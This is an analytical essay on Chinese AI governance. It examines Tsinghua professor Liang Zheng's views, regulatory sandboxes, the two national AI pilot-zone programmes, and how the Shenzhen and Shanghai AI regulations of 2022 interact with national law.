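# Liang Zheng on regulatory sandboxes and local AI pilot zones in China

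## Who Liang Zheng is, and what sandboxes and pilot zones are

Liang Zheng (梁正) is a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing and vice dean of its Institute for AI International Governance. At the time of his interview with CGTN (2024), the international arm of Chinese state television, he also directed Tsinghua's research centre on AI governance and was deputy director of its centre for science and technology policy. He trained as an economist. An older staff profile, Tsinghua University's *Liang Zheng*, lists a doctorate from Nankai University in 2003, a move to Tsinghua the same year, and research on innovation policy, intellectual property, technical standards and the globalisation of research and development. So he came to AI regulation from studying how governments support new technologies, and he told CGTN that regulation would help the AI industry grow.

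Liang favours flexible rules that follow particular uses of AI. Such rules need evidence, and in China much of it is supposed to come from cities. A ministry that writes one rule for the whole country has nothing to compare it with, and it discovers a mistake only after the rule has affected everyone. A city can try a rule for driverless taxis on a few streets, or a rule for AI in two hospitals, see what goes wrong and who complains, and change it. But the city may be unlike the rest of the country, it may want investment more than knowledge, and it may have no legal power to try anything that national law forbids.

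### Agile governance

In the Chinese policy debate, making rules quickly and correcting them later is called agile governance (敏捷治理). The idea belongs more to Xue Lan, the dean of Liang's institute, than to Liang. Xue explained it to Kuo in *Agile Governance*, a podcast episode recorded in Dalian in the summer of 2026. In ordinary rule-making, he said, officials review all the evidence, try to leave no gaps, and take the draft through experts and stakeholders, but AI has changed by the time they finish. He argued that regulators therefore have to move fast instead of trying to be comprehensive, stop treating companies as adversaries, and favor light-touch tools. When Kuo asked how this differs from deregulation, Xue said that the function of governance stays the same and only the way of achieving it changes.

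Xue (2026), a speech from the same year in *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, gives a better idea of why it might matter where a trial takes place. Xue compared today's language models to early car engines, which were of little use to society before there were roads, driving licences, traffic law and insurance. He recalled a visit to the California Public Utilities Commission, whose representatives thought driverless trucks were technically ready for long-haul routes. They still expected slow adoption because the truck drivers' unions were strongly opposed, an obstacle that a laboratory test would not reveal. The speech lists regulatory sandboxes among the institutions AI needs, alongside auditing and certification, but does not say how a sandbox should work.

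### How a regulatory sandbox works

A regulatory sandbox lets chosen firms test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, with some rules relaxed or clarified. The model spread from Britain, where the Financial Conduct Authority opened a sandbox for financial technology firms about ten years ago. By February 2025 the Datasphere Initiative had counted more than 60 sandboxes for AI, data and technology worldwide, according to the OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*.

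Luo Zhimin and Hong Yifan, two law scholars in Beijing, propose a design for the whole sandbox process in China in *Construction of Regulatory Sandbox for Generative AI* (2026). They present the sandbox as a tool of agile governance, citing a 2018 World Economic Forum report on that subject and a 2019 article by Xue and Zhao Jing. In their scheme, a firm applies and the regulator checks the project against six principles. The product should be substantially new, pose risks that call for regulatory attention, be mature enough to test, serve the public interest and be meant for the domestic market. Small and micro firms get preference.

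Once the regulator admits a firm, the supervised test begins and the exemptions from rules take effect. Luo and Hong would limit each exemption by time, application scenario (the defined real-world use being tested) and type of user. For example, a medical chatbot might be tested for six months in one hospital, with adult outpatients only. Throughout the test, the firm discloses information and stays in contact with the regulator.

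"Relief" covers several different things. Nabil (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandboxes*, mentions regulatory guidance, faster registration and waivers of specific rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* describes the usual bargain as oversight combined with reduced enforcement, which leaves the rule in place but makes punishment less likely. The difference matters in China because any regulator can give advice, but only a body with the right legal power can waive a rule.

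Sandboxes also raise the question of who is liable for harm. If the chatbot gives a patient bad advice, the patient can still sue the firm, even if the regulator has promised not to fine it. The EU's AI Act devotes a chapter to sandboxes, which Zhang Guangwei (2024) assesses for lessons for China in *欧盟人工智能监管沙盒制度的功能、局限及其启示*. Zhang considers it a defect that the Act gives participants no ground for reducing their liability to people they injure. Firms have reason to agree, because the test exposes them to lawsuits over a product that everyone agrees is unfinished. But somebody has to bear the loss, and the patient gained least from the experiment. Zhang advises China to make clear who is liable, and to tighten both data protection inside the sandbox and the arrangements for leaving it.

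When a firm exits the sandbox, the regulator judges how the test went. Luo and Hong distinguish five possible verdicts. The firm completes its remaining obligations and deals properly with the data and personal information it collected. The firm and the regulator then write an exit report together.

Whether the regulator learns anything from a sandbox depends on that report. The OECD gives some encouraging cases. Spain ran a pilot on the EU's requirements for high-risk AI, and in December 2025 its AI supervision agency published guidance based on what it had learned. A Singaporean pilot paired 17 firms and organisations deploying AI with 16 specialist testers. One chatbot that handled English queries safely leaked confidential information when testers prompted it in Mandarin, the kind of fault a rule-maker would miss without practical testing. But South Korea, which has long experience of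 regulatory experiments in many sectors, still finds it hard to turn the results into better rules.

Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, is more sceptical. After ten years, the available evidence suggests that sandboxes benefit the technology firms that take part, but Allen finds that it doesn't show whether they have improved regulation or whether the resulting products benefit anyone else. This is a serious problem for the argument that sandboxes help regulators learn, because a scheme can be popular with its participants even if the regulator learns nothing from it.

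### What nine countries' AI sandboxes have in common

*From Static to Agile*, by Lü Yue, Chen Xu and colleagues (2026), is the broadest Chinese comparison so far, covering the procedures of AI sandboxes in nine countries. Its framework is "experimentalist governance", a theory in which a central authority sets broad goals, lets those closer to the problem pursue them in their own way, and revises the goals in light of the results. They found four mechanisms: setting goals, letting participants run the experiment themselves, supervising with feedback, and reviewing and adjusting.

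Beyond these common features, countries' sandboxes differ, and mechanism design is still exploratory. Lü and colleagues say the differences lie in the legal authority for the sandbox, the limits of regulation inside it, and how it is governed. If it is unclear which law authorises a waiver, for example, a firm cannot know whether the waiver will hold up in court.

They recommend that China adopt separate sandboxes for separate sectors, measurable entry criteria with a scoring system, a structure for cooperation among the parties involved, and mutual recognition of results between countries, which suggests where they see weaknesses. Scored criteria would make it harder for an official to admit a favoured local company. Separate sandboxes also make sense because hospital and road regulators deal with different injuries, and Luo and Hong likewise doubt that a single undifferentiated AI sandbox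 would work. Lü and colleagues are confident that sandboxes improve rules through constant feedback, but Allen's objection stands, because a comparison of procedures can show only that a channel for feedback exists, not that regulators use it.

### Sandboxes, pilot zones and local regulations

Chinese discussions often mention sandboxes, pilot zones and local regulations together. All three involve local trials, but they have different legal effects. In a sandbox for driverless taxis, for example, one named company might get permission to run 50 cars without a safety driver for a year, while its competitors get no such permission. In a pilot zone, the city government tries out policies across its area without exempting anyone from existing rules. It might release traffic data, pay for roadside sensors or fund a study of what happens to taxi drivers' incomes. A local regulation is passed by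 a local people's congress or its standing committee and binds every operator in the city, including those that never asked to take part in a trial.

A local regulation may set up a sandbox, and a pilot zone may contain one. Luo and Hong cite an April 2024 news report on the results of a "regulatory sandbox" at an AI data training base in Beijing, a city that already had pilot zone status.

### The two pilot zone programmes

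China has two national programmes of AI pilot zones, under different ministries and with nearly identical names.

| | Innovation and development pilot zones (试验区) | Innovation and application pilot zones (先导区) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry | Science and Technology | Industry and Information Technology |
| Main purpose | Technology demonstrations, policy trials, social experiments | AI industry and the use of AI in other industries |
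| Beijing joined | February 2019 | February 2021 |
| Shanghai joined | May 2019 | May 2019 (Pudong New Area) |
| Shenzhen joined | October 2019 | October 2019 |
| Number of zones | 18 by November 2021 | 11 by October 2022 |

The science ministry's programme is the closer of the two to a regulatory experiment. Its founding text, the Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2019), calls for each zone to demonstrate AI in fields from farming to elderly care, build data and computing infrastructure, and run policy trials in areas such as data openness, intellectual property, security management and taxation. It also calls for long-term "social experiments", in which the zone keeps objective records of how AI affects behaviour, employment and incomes. Of all the tasks in the official documents,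 this one best shows what a city can find out, because measuring how a particular use of AI changed wages takes years of records from one place, not just a survey ordered by a ministry.

To become a zone, a city drafts a plan and its provincial government reviews it. The ministry then convenes experts, including some from the national AI governance committee that Xue Lan chairs, and decides whether to approve the zone. The city needs universities or institutes with serious AI research, a core AI industry worth more than 5 billion yuan and related industries worth more than 20 billion, good data infrastructure, and its own AI plan and special fund. Counties with obvious strengths in AI can also apply. An approved zone reports every December and proposes measures that other places could copy, which the ministry summarises for the country.

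Those conditions make sense for building an industry, but they make it harder to learn about regulation because they select the cities where AI is most likely to go well. A data policy that works in Shenzhen, with its engineers and tax revenue, may fail in a poor inland city for reasons that would not show up in a pilot zone.

Beijing and Shanghai joined before the ministry issued its guidelines in August 2019, so the ministry was itself experimenting before it settled the procedure. By March 2020 it had announced 11 zones, according to CSET's *China Creates National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zones*. In September 2020 it replaced the guidelines with a revised *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2020). The revision put more weight on solving major problems in AI research and commercialisation,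 and kept the target of about 20 zones by 2023. A table of approvals, *The timeline and key priorities for establishing China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, lists 18 zones, the last three dated November 2021. The following month a vice-minister gave the number as 17, according to Xinhua's *17 AI pilot zones built in China* (2021). One entry in the table is a county, Deqing in Zhejiang province, so counting only cities would give 17, which may explain the difference.

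The industry ministry's zones have a more commercial purpose. Zhou (2019), in *Jinan-Qingdao and Shenzhen to Build AI Application Pilot Zone after Shanghai*, reports that Pudong, the first zone, was tasked with building a cluster of AI companies, spreading AI into manufacturing, medicine, transport and finance, and setting up a support system for innovation. Shenzhen and a joint Jinan-Qingdao zone followed, chosen for their relatively complete AI supply chains. Five more zones, including Beijing, brought the total to eight in February 2021, and Changsha, Nanjing and Wuhan brought it to 11 in 2022.

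The targets for these zones are mostly economic. Changsha's goal was a core AI industry of 30 billion yuan by 2025, according to the Hunan Provincial Government's *MIIT Approves Changsha to Establish National AI Innovation and Application Pilot Zone* (2022). The Nanjing city government's plan, *南京国家人工智能创新应用先导区建设实施方案* (2022), set targets of 50 billion yuan in revenue, five industrial parks and 100 key companies for the same year. Nanjing also promised to explore an "inclusive and prudent" policy system for trying things first. Officials responsible for both will probably give priority to the industrial parks, because parks can be counted and it is much harder to say when a policy system has been explored.

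### Whether a pilot zone can set aside national rules

In its 2019 guidelines, the science ministry urges cities to explore boldly and promises support through policies and resources. The guidelines contain no clause that lets a zone waive a national rule, and they do not specify what should happen when a local trial conflicts with a national law. This is unsurprising, since a ministry cannot exempt anyone from a statute that the legislature passed.

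Wang Jianxue (2022), in *改革型地方立法变通机制的反思与重构*, a study of local laws that adapt national ones for reform, traces the power to depart from national law instead to a series of grants by the National People's Congress and its standing committee. Guangdong and Fujian provinces received the first in 1981, for their special economic zones. Hainan followed in 1988, and the cities of Shenzhen, Xiamen, Shantou and Zhuhai between 1992 and 1996. Shenzhen therefore had this power more than twenty years before it became an AI pilot zone, and zone status did not expand it. Wang accepts that such grants have served China's reforms well by allowing places to try things first, but wants stricter limits. Wang argues that a local departure should advance the reform it is meant to serve, go no further than necessary, and do more good than the harm it causes by making the law less uniform across the country.

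Luo and Hong apparently go further and oppose using legislation in reform pilot zones as the legal basis for AI sandboxes at all. The English abstract of their article calls it "permissible" for such legislation to adapt national rules for a sandbox, but the next sentence begins with "Instead" and offers two other routes, so the abstract is almost certainly missing a "not". The two routes are a decision by the national legislature or its standing committee, and a chapter in a unified AI law, which China does not have. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that delegates to the legislature proposed such a law in June 2025, and describes the present system as a collection of separate rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI.

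Those rules also apply inside pilot zones. A city with no special grant of authority can offer companies advice, faster paperwork, public data and money, and may learn a fair amount from doing so, but it cannot exempt a chatbot developer from the national measures on generative AI. Shenzhen and Shanghai each passed an AI regulation in 2022, and Shenzhen had more freedom than most cities in writing its own because of its grant from the 1990s.

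## What the Shenzhen and Shanghai AI regulations of 2022 allow

The standing committee of the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress passed the *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen* (2022) on 30 August, to take effect on 1 November. Its counterpart in Shanghai passed the *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2022) on 22 September, and they took effect on 1 October, a month before Shenzhen's.

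Each regulation has been described as the first of its kind in China. Shenzhen's official explanation of its regulation calls it "China's first special legislation for the AI industry", and Shenzhen Daily's *Legislation allows city to pilot AI products and services* (2022) repeated the description. China Briefing's *Artificial Intelligence in China* had already called it the first in 2021, when it was still a draft. According to Asia News Network's *Shanghai regulation to help boost AI* (2022), Shanghai's was the first at the level of a province or municipality. Both claims can be true, because Shanghai has the same rank as a province, while Shenzhen is a city within Guangdong province.

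Shenzhen's explanation also shows that the regulation was itself meant as a trial. In October 2020 the central leadership told Shenzhen to take the lead in several new fields, including AI and self-driving vehicles. The explanation concludes that the city should use its special legislative power to experiment in AI.

### Support for industry

Both regulations are mostly industrial policy, dealing mainly with research, infrastructure, recruitment and places to use AI. The governance chapter takes up ten of the 73 articles in Shenzhen's regulation and seven of the 72 in Shanghai's.

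| | Shenzhen | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A public data platform with sharing rules for AI (Art. 31) | A regularly updated list of open public data, including data on health and self-driving (Art. 18) |
| Computing power | Use of the national supercomputing centre in the city and other public facilities (Art. 34) | Public computing power, with easy access for smaller companies (Art. 13) |
| Procurement | State bodies take the lead in using AI (Art. 38) | State bodies and state-owned companies take the lead in buying AI (Art. 46), in some cases without an open tender (Art. 47) |
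| Funding | More research money, grants for upgrading factories, public investment funds (Arts. 19, 41, 55) | Special funds, subsidised loans, a public AI fund (Arts. 31, 33) |

None of these measures needs much legal power, since a city can spend its own money and publish its own data, but some of them help with experiments. Both cities must publish lists of application scenarios where they want AI products (Article 43 in Shenzhen, Article 48 in Shanghai), and Shanghai must also provide real settings for tests. For a start-up with a new robot, finding a hospital willing to try it may matter more than getting a legal waiver.

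### Provisions for experiments

Article 44 of the Shenzhen regulations contains the clearest permission in either text. It allows tests, experiments and pilots of low-risk AI products and services that have no national or local standard but meet advanced international standards or specifications. It excludes areas involving national security, the public interest or people's personal safety.

Shanghai's nearest equivalent, Article 65, directs regulators to revise or abolish rules as AI changes, and to "explore" tiered governance and sandboxes. The Chinese text uses the standard term for sandbox supervision (沙盒监管), which Shenzhen's regulation does not use. China Daily's *Shanghai rolls out regulation to promote AI industry development* (2022) highlighted the sandbox as a flexible way of supervising new technology. But Article 65 has no entry criteria, time limit or exit procedure, so it authorises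 officials to design a sandbox but does not create one.

Both cities sort AI by risk. Shenzhen requires assessment and risk warnings in advance for high-risk applications, but only disclosure beforehand and tracking afterwards for medium- and low-risk ones (Article 66). Shanghai puts high-risk products on a list and reviews whether they are necessary, legitimate and controllable. For other products, it relies on disclosure beforehand and control afterwards. Neither text defines "high-risk", and both leave the details to later measures by the city government, so a company reading either regulation in 2022 could not be sure which tier its product belonged to.

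Article 65 of Shanghai's regulation also lets city departments draw up a list of minor violations in AI development that they will not punish. Instead they criticise the company, give it guidance or call it in for a talk. Shenzhen's regulation has no such clause.

The two cities' ethics committees have different roles. Shenzhen's committee is responsible for writing ethical norms, studying the effects of algorithms on privacy and jobs, and checking whether companies follow the norms (Article 65). However, the city's industry department, whose job is to develop the AI industry, does the committee's daily work. Shanghai's committee of experts writes guidelines, assesses risks in areas such as health and public safety, and advises the government (Article 66), but it has no express power to supervise companies.

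Both regulations also prohibit some uses of AI, such as discriminating against users, violating their privacy or using algorithms to overcharge them (Article 72 in Shenzhen, Article 67 in Shanghai). Neither sets its own fines. Shenzhen's refers instead to the Civil Code and to national laws on security, personal information and consumer protection.

Article 67 of Shenzhen's regulations requires the city's science department to run social experiments on how AI affects behaviour, incomes, employment and fairness, and to keep accumulating data. The science ministry had issued guidelines asking its pilot zones to do the same, and Shenzhen made it a legal duty.

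### A delivery robot in both cities

Suppose a company has built a suitcase-sized robot that carries parcels from the lobby of an office building to the desks upstairs. The robot seems low-risk, and no national or local standard covers it.

In Shenzhen, the company would rely on Article 44. It would have to find an advanced international standard that the robot meets, and persuade the city that the robot is low-risk and that the trial does not involve personal safety. On a strict reading, this last condition would rule out almost every robot that moves, because any machine that shares a corridor with people can knock somebody over. Officials would presumably read it more loosely, but the regulation does not name the department that decides or provide a way to apply.

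If the city accepts the robot, Article 66 requires the company to disclose the trial beforehand and the city to track it afterwards. Article 72 also requires the company to assess the possible harm itself. Article 44 sets no end date, but it covers only products without a standard, so the permission would lapse once the city or the country wrote one. This makes sense if the trial helps regulators write that standard, but Article 44 does not require a report on the results. A company that discovers its robot frightens elderly visitors has little reason to disclose this voluntarily.

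The company may need a different permission to use public roads. Shenzhen has a separate regulation for intelligent connected vehicles, in force since August 2022, which gives practical details that the AI regulation lacks. The version amended in May 2026 covers cars that an automated system can drive. A suitcase-sized robot may not count as a car, but a driverless delivery van would. The company would have to apply to the city and get temporary test plates from the traffic police (Article 13). It could run the van without a driver only in areas the police have marked out (Article 34). If it tested the van without permission, the police could impound the van and fine the company 100,000 to 500,000 yuan (Article 56). If a highly automated van caused an accident while driving itself and was at fault, its owner or manager would have to compensate the victim (Article 53).

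In Shanghai, the company would not have to find an international standard or show that no local one exists. To promote trial use, Article 65 provides for disclosure beforehand and control afterwards for low- and medium-risk products. But it leaves the procedure to the city government, so the company would have a weaker claim to start its trial than under Shenzhen's Article 44. Article 42 might help it more. It encourages robot makers and their customers to use leasing and service contracts, and calls on city departments to get industry bodies to write standards for robot safety tests. Officials could let the company off with a warning for a minor violation on their list. Article 43 covers tests of connected vehicles on public roads, which need separate rules from three city departments.

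### What each city may change in national law

Shenzhen's text is a special economic zone regulation, while Shanghai's is an ordinary local regulation. Under its first article, Shanghai's regulation is based on national laws and on administrative regulations, which are made by the State Council, China's cabinet. The first article of Shenzhen's Chinese text bases it on the "basic principles" (基本原则) of those laws and regulations, a phrase that the English translation leaves out. The phrase matters because a special economic zone regulation may depart from the details of national law.

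The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets the limits on local regulations. Under Article 80, Shanghai may pass regulations as long as they do not contravene the constitution, national laws or administrative regulations, so it cannot make exceptions to national law. Article 82 generally lets a locality legislate first where the state has not yet done so. Once a national law or administrative regulation takes effect, any local provision that contradicts it is void, and the city has to revise or repeal it.

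Article 84 lets Shenzhen make regulations for its special economic zone under a grant of power from the National People's Congress. Its authorised adaptations of national law prevail inside the zone (Article 101). Shenzhen must explain each adaptation when it files the regulation with the national authorities (Article 109). If a regulation exceeds the grant or defeats its purpose, the body that made the grant can annul the regulation and, if necessary, revoke the grant (Article 108).

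If the State Council required a human attendant to walk beside every delivery robot, Shanghai could not waive the rule by ordinary local regulation, however safe its trials had been. Shenzhen could write an exception for its own zone, as long as the exception respected the basic principles of national law.

But Shenzhen's AI regulation makes little use of this power. Its trial rule applies only where there is no standard, and Shanghai could fill that kind of gap too. Shenzhen's vehicle regulation makes more use of the power by letting manufacturers sell and register a vehicle listed in either the national product catalogue or Shenzhen's own (Article 20). A driverless car can therefore use the city's roads without a national listing.

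Shanghai has a similar power, but only for Pudong, which the industry ministry made its first AI pilot zone. In April 2021, a central policy document proposed letting the city make regulations for Pudong on the model of the special economic zones, and the national legislature then granted the power. After little more than two years, Shanghai's justice bureau counted 18 such regulations, the quickest of which had taken two or three months. The 2022 AI regulation applies to the whole city and is not one of them. Its Article 50 calls for more trials of driverless vehicles, AI medical devices and drones in Pudong, but the trials have to follow existing national and city rules.

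Article 11 of the Legislation Law reserves some matters for national law, including crime and punishment, the basic civil and tax systems, and the basic rules of finance and foreign trade. Ordinary local regulations cannot cover these matters even where national law has a gap. Shanghai could not, for instance, promise a robotics company immunity from prosecution if its robot killed someone.

Article 16 lets the National People's Congress and its standing committee authorise a trial that suspends part of a law for a fixed time and within a fixed area. If the trial works, they amend the law. If it is too early for that, they extend the trial or restore the old rule. The State Council can likewise suspend parts of its own administrative regulations (Article 79), but cities cannot order such suspensions themselves. This mechanism is the closest thing to a regulatory sandbox with a proper exit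 in the Chinese legislation discussed here, and Luo and Hong recommend a decision of this kind as one of two legal bases for AI sandboxes.

### What followed by 2026

Neither city appears to have amended its AI regulation. A copy of Shenzhen's regulation downloaded from a Chinese legal database in April 2024 marks it as in force, and Shanghai's official English text records only its adoption in 2022. Shenzhen revised its vehicle regulation in 2026. Under the new version, the city may explore opening whole districts, or all of Shenzhen, to road tests (Article 17), and officials are to make it easier to test vehicles of the same model in batches (Article 14).

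The industrial provisions of both AI regulations have led to plenty of activity. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization issued *上海人工智能示范应用清单（2023）* (2023) expressly to implement the city's regulation. This list of demonstration uses begins with large AI models in fields such as manufacturing, finance and medicine. The Shenzhen Municipal Government has issued its fourth list of scenarios, *“城市+AI”应用场景清单（第四批）*, which has 50 entries for government services alone. One is an assistant for public enquiries that should answer more than 90% of questions correctly.

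Shenzhen also supports AI financially. Xinhua's *China's tech hub Shenzhen to launch 10 bln yuan fund* (2025) reported the city's plans for an AI and robotics fund, along with subsidies of up to 60% of a company's computing costs. The city's voucher scheme provides 500 million yuan for training AI models, according to Xinhua Silk Road, and smaller sums for data and model use.

There is much less evidence that the provisions for experiments have been put into effect. It is unclear whether Shenzhen ever issued its measures on risk tiers or set up its ethics committee, or whether Shanghai issued the procedures that Article 65 calls for. In its review of 2025, the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission lists, under the heading of better governance, new measures on wider use of AI, computing, open-source software, robotics and manufacturing. Judging by their titles, these measures mostly provide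 more support for industry.

Shanghai's industry regulator issued a leniency list that runs from May 2023 to May 2028, but its stated legal basis is the national law on administrative penalties and city guidance on minor violations, not the AI regulation. The list's first entry is the unlicensed use of radio frequencies. The practice predates the regulation. *Companies given pass on minor breaches* (2019) describes an earlier Shanghai list of 34 violations, including misleading advertisements and faulty firefighting equipment.

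National rules have begun to cover some of the same ground. Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law, highlighting safe AI development* (2025) reports that the Cybersecurity Law gained an article on AI, in force since January 2026. Any provision in Shanghai's regulation that contradicted it would now be void. CADE's *China introduces trial ethics rules for AI research and development* reports that the industry ministry and nine other departments have issued trial measures on ethics reviews for AI research. Ministry rules do not automatically override a local regulation. If the two conflict and it is unclear which applies, Article 106 of the Legislation Law sends the question to the State Council. The State Council can itself decide in the city's favour, but if it favours the ministry, it must refer the matter to the national legislature's standing committee.

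## Liang Zheng's public views on experimental AI regulation

Liang has spoken and written a good deal about AI regulation, but he does not appear to have commented publicly on the Shenzhen and Shanghai regulations. He also does not mention regulatory sandboxes or pilot zones in his interviews, articles and speeches from 2024 to 2026. His books may cover them. In 2023 he published one on agile and coordinated AI governance and another, written with Xue Lan and two other colleagues, on governance frameworks.

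In his shorter public work, Liang argues more generally for some firm limits on AI, other rules that regulators can revise as they learn, and attention to how people actually use AI. Someone who accepts these views has good reason to favor local trials, but still needs an argument for holding them in cities.

### Red lines and provisional rules in 2024

In a March 2024 interview with CGTN, Liang responded to companies' complaints that they were already developing slowly and that new norms would slow them further. He said that without a red line, "the risk of its development is greater". He did not explain how, but a company that doesn't know what the regulator will forbid may spend a year on a product it can never sell, and one competitor's scandal can bring a crackdown on the whole industry. Liang did not specify where the red lines should be.

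*人工智能软法治理的优化进路* (Zeng Xiong, Liang and Zhang Hui, June 2024) contains Liang's fullest case for experiment. It examines "soft law", the ethical codes, technical standards, industry pledges and other norms that the state does not enforce. Like Xue, they think ordinary law-making is too slow for AI, and they think soft law can serve as a trial version. A standards body or industry association issues a norm, companies try it, and the body fixes any problems with it. Once the norm is mature, the legislature makes it binding. The European Union did something similar, issuing ethics guidelines for AI in 2019 and proposing its AI Act in 2021.

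Zeng, Liang and Zhang Hui write that regulators and companies are equally ignorant about AI and so have to "cross the river by feeling the stones" together. The saying is associated with China's economic reforms, many of which began as local trials. But the experimenters in the article are mostly companies, industry associations and standards bodies, not cities.

The three write that soft law often works badly in China. They report that an internet industry association had issued dozens of pledges and appeals but seldom heard from companies that they helped. Megvii, Tencent and Alibaba had set up ethics committees, but the three found no published review cases or transparency reports from them. Standards bodies tend to discuss drafts with industry insiders and consult the public only after the text is settled, which puts small companies at a disadvantage. In July 2023, 16 carmakers, including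 BYD and Tesla, signed a pledge with a clause against "abnormal" pricing. The auto industry association soon deleted the clause because it went against the spirit of China's Anti-Monopoly Law.

These failures matter for local trials too, because a city can announce a flexible scheme that nobody monitors. The article proposes official review of soft law, outside audits, annual transparency reports and lighter penalties for companies that comply. It also calls on China to speed up AI legislation, because soft law works poorly without binding law behind it.

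The article does not say whether the statute he wants should be a single comprehensive AI law. The national legislature was in less of a hurry than Liang. MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025) reports that Zhou Guangquan, vice-chair of its Constitution and Law Committee, saw no immediate urgency for a comprehensive law and was reluctant to borrow the EU's risk-based approach. Liang's view of the EU approach is fairly close to Zhou's, since he and his co-authors thought its fixed risk tiers might fail when applied to generative AI. By June 2026 the official position had moved. *中国人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, notes that China had committed to more research on AI legislation and to drafting a law.

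### The institute's draft with Alibaba

*全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, a draft paper from around mid-2024 by Liang's institute and the technology company Alibaba, discusses the pilot zones and the 2022 regulations. Two authors came from Alibaba and two from the institute. Liang was one of two reviewers, so the draft is evidence of the institute's position but only weak evidence of his own.

Liang Zheng and co-authors divide China's AI policies into those that promote development and those that prevent risk. They classify the science ministry's 18 pilot zones and both cities' regulations as development policies, and national ethics documents as risk prevention. They do not present the zones as places where regulators learn what to forbid.

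Their one argument that would support local trials is that only the people who develop and use AI can directly perceive its risks. A hospital that uses a diagnostic system every day will notice faults that an official in Beijing would not think to ask about. But they conclude instead that governments should listen more to industry. They also warn against treating possible risks as if they had already occurred, and call a lack of development the greatest risk. Alibaba sells AI models and has an obvious interest in both conclusions.

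### Flexible governance and open scenarios, 2025 and 2026

Liang made a similar point about development under his own name in *China shaping AI governance mechanism*, published in China Daily on 6 February 2025. He wrote that China holds that "the failure to achieve development constitutes the greatest insecurity". Most of the article concerns international cooperation. Liang argued that existing governance could no longer keep pace with AI, and that without preparation AI could develop faster than regulation, with catastrophic results. He wrote that China was exploring a "flexible governance model", in which governments, scientists and industry manage risks together and share what works. Tsinghua's Chinese summary of the article calls this agile governance. Liang did not name a city or describe a procedure for deciding when a rule has failed.

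GMT8 Press' *Two-way connectivity of supply and demand* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Liang wanted to use open application scenarios, innovative policies and moderate subsidies to lower the costs of using AI and the barriers to its acceptance. It is a one-sentence news item that misspells his name and doesn't say on what occasion he spoke. To open a scenario, a public body or company typically offers a real setting for a product, such as a port for driverless trucks. Shenzhen and Shanghai had already made it a legal duty to publish lists of scenarios.

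Cities do seem to need such measures. Zheng Xinyu (2026) reported in *江苏南京提速建设“人工智能+”先导城市* that when Nanjing's legislators first considered a draft AI regulation in July 2026, an official from the city's industry bureau said many new products still could not find a suitable place to be used. Nanjing had a national pilot zone and AI-related industries worth more than 300 billion yuan. But opening a scenario is not the same as running a regulatory experiment. If the port buys ten trucks and is satisfied with them, the manufacturer has gained a customer, but the regulator has learned something only if somebody recorded the near misses.

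Liang came closest to a general theory in a keynote on 17 April 2026, at an online conference that his institute, I-AIIG, held with a research institute in Barcelona. According to I-AIIG's own report, *Professor Liang Zheng Delivers Keynote Speech at Online Conference* (2026), he described China's approach as increasingly "scenario-based" and called for a "dynamic balance" between development and risk prevention. He also thought China and Europe had much to offer each other in autonomous driving and healthcare, and should talk more about standards.

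The principle of a dynamic balance is easy to accept because it leaves open what should shift the balance. A good trial plan settles in advance, for example, whether a city should halve its driverless taxi fleet, suspend it or wait for more data after two serious accidents in a month. The reported remarks do not go into such detail. The newspaper article and the keynote also mix description of Chinese policy with advice, so the 2024 journal article is a better guide to what Liang himself would change.

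### From flexible rules to local trials

Together, Liang's statements make most of the case for experimental regulation. Regulators do not know enough about AI to write lasting rules, so they should start with rules they can correct. The risks depend partly on how AI is used, so regulators should look at particular scenarios. They can still set firm red lines while experimenting, because these make clear to companies what is not open to trial.

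Extending this to cities is an inference that Liang does not make in these statements. Local governments run or supervise many hospitals, streets and schools, so a city is well placed to try a rule on a small scale.

Zhang Linghan's *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), an article for China Daily, describes China's national approach as rapid, targeted responses to concrete problems rather than one overarching law. If national regulators can already act quickly, speed alone would not justify having Shenzhen regulate first. They would need Shenzhen to test whether a rule works before it applies nationwide.

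Other Chinese scholars argue for experimentation more openly. Xu, in *Experimentalist Governance*, proposes a whole system for governing AI, based on the theory that Lü and colleagues used to compare sandboxes. The government would coordinate, companies would lead, researchers would provide support and the public would take part. Xu lists exemption from liability, risk management and protection of rights among the necessary mechanisms. Ling Bin and Ma Runyi (2025), in *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管*, compare countries on four dimensions, one of which is local experiment. They class China and Britain as having "partner-style" regulation, in contrast to the EU's paternalism and America's night-watchman approach. The main difficulty with partner-style regulation is that a regulator working as a company's partner may not want to hear that its product is dangerous.

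### Whether local AI laws protect the public

Angela Zhang, a legal scholar who studies Chinese technology regulation, argued in 2024 that China's local AI laws mainly signal support for growth and do little to protect the public. If she is right, a city that runs a trial under such a law might learn how to attract AI companies but not how to regulate them.

The texts give Angela Zhang's view plenty of support. The Shanghai regulation opens by listing its aims, which are high-quality development, innovation, the integration of AI into the economy and daily life, and a world-class industrial cluster. Neither Shanghai nor Shenzhen set its own fines, and there is little sign that either put its risk tiers into effect. Nanjing's 2026 draft suggests that the pattern has continued. Zheng's report on the draft mentions support for one-person companies and open-source communities, and a city legislator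 presents the draft as a way to help Nanjing become a leading city for AI. Even the draft paper by Liang's institute and Alibaba classifies the 2022 regulations as development measures, much as Angela Zhang does.

The best reply to Angela Zhang is that a local promotion law is only one part of the system, since national laws also protect people in Shenzhen. Protection may also come at the end of an experiment. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* that regulation of autonomous driving and financial AI moved from local pilots to national standards, with data governance and public safety measures to manage the risks. On this view, Zhang is judging the first stage by protections that only the last stage can provide.

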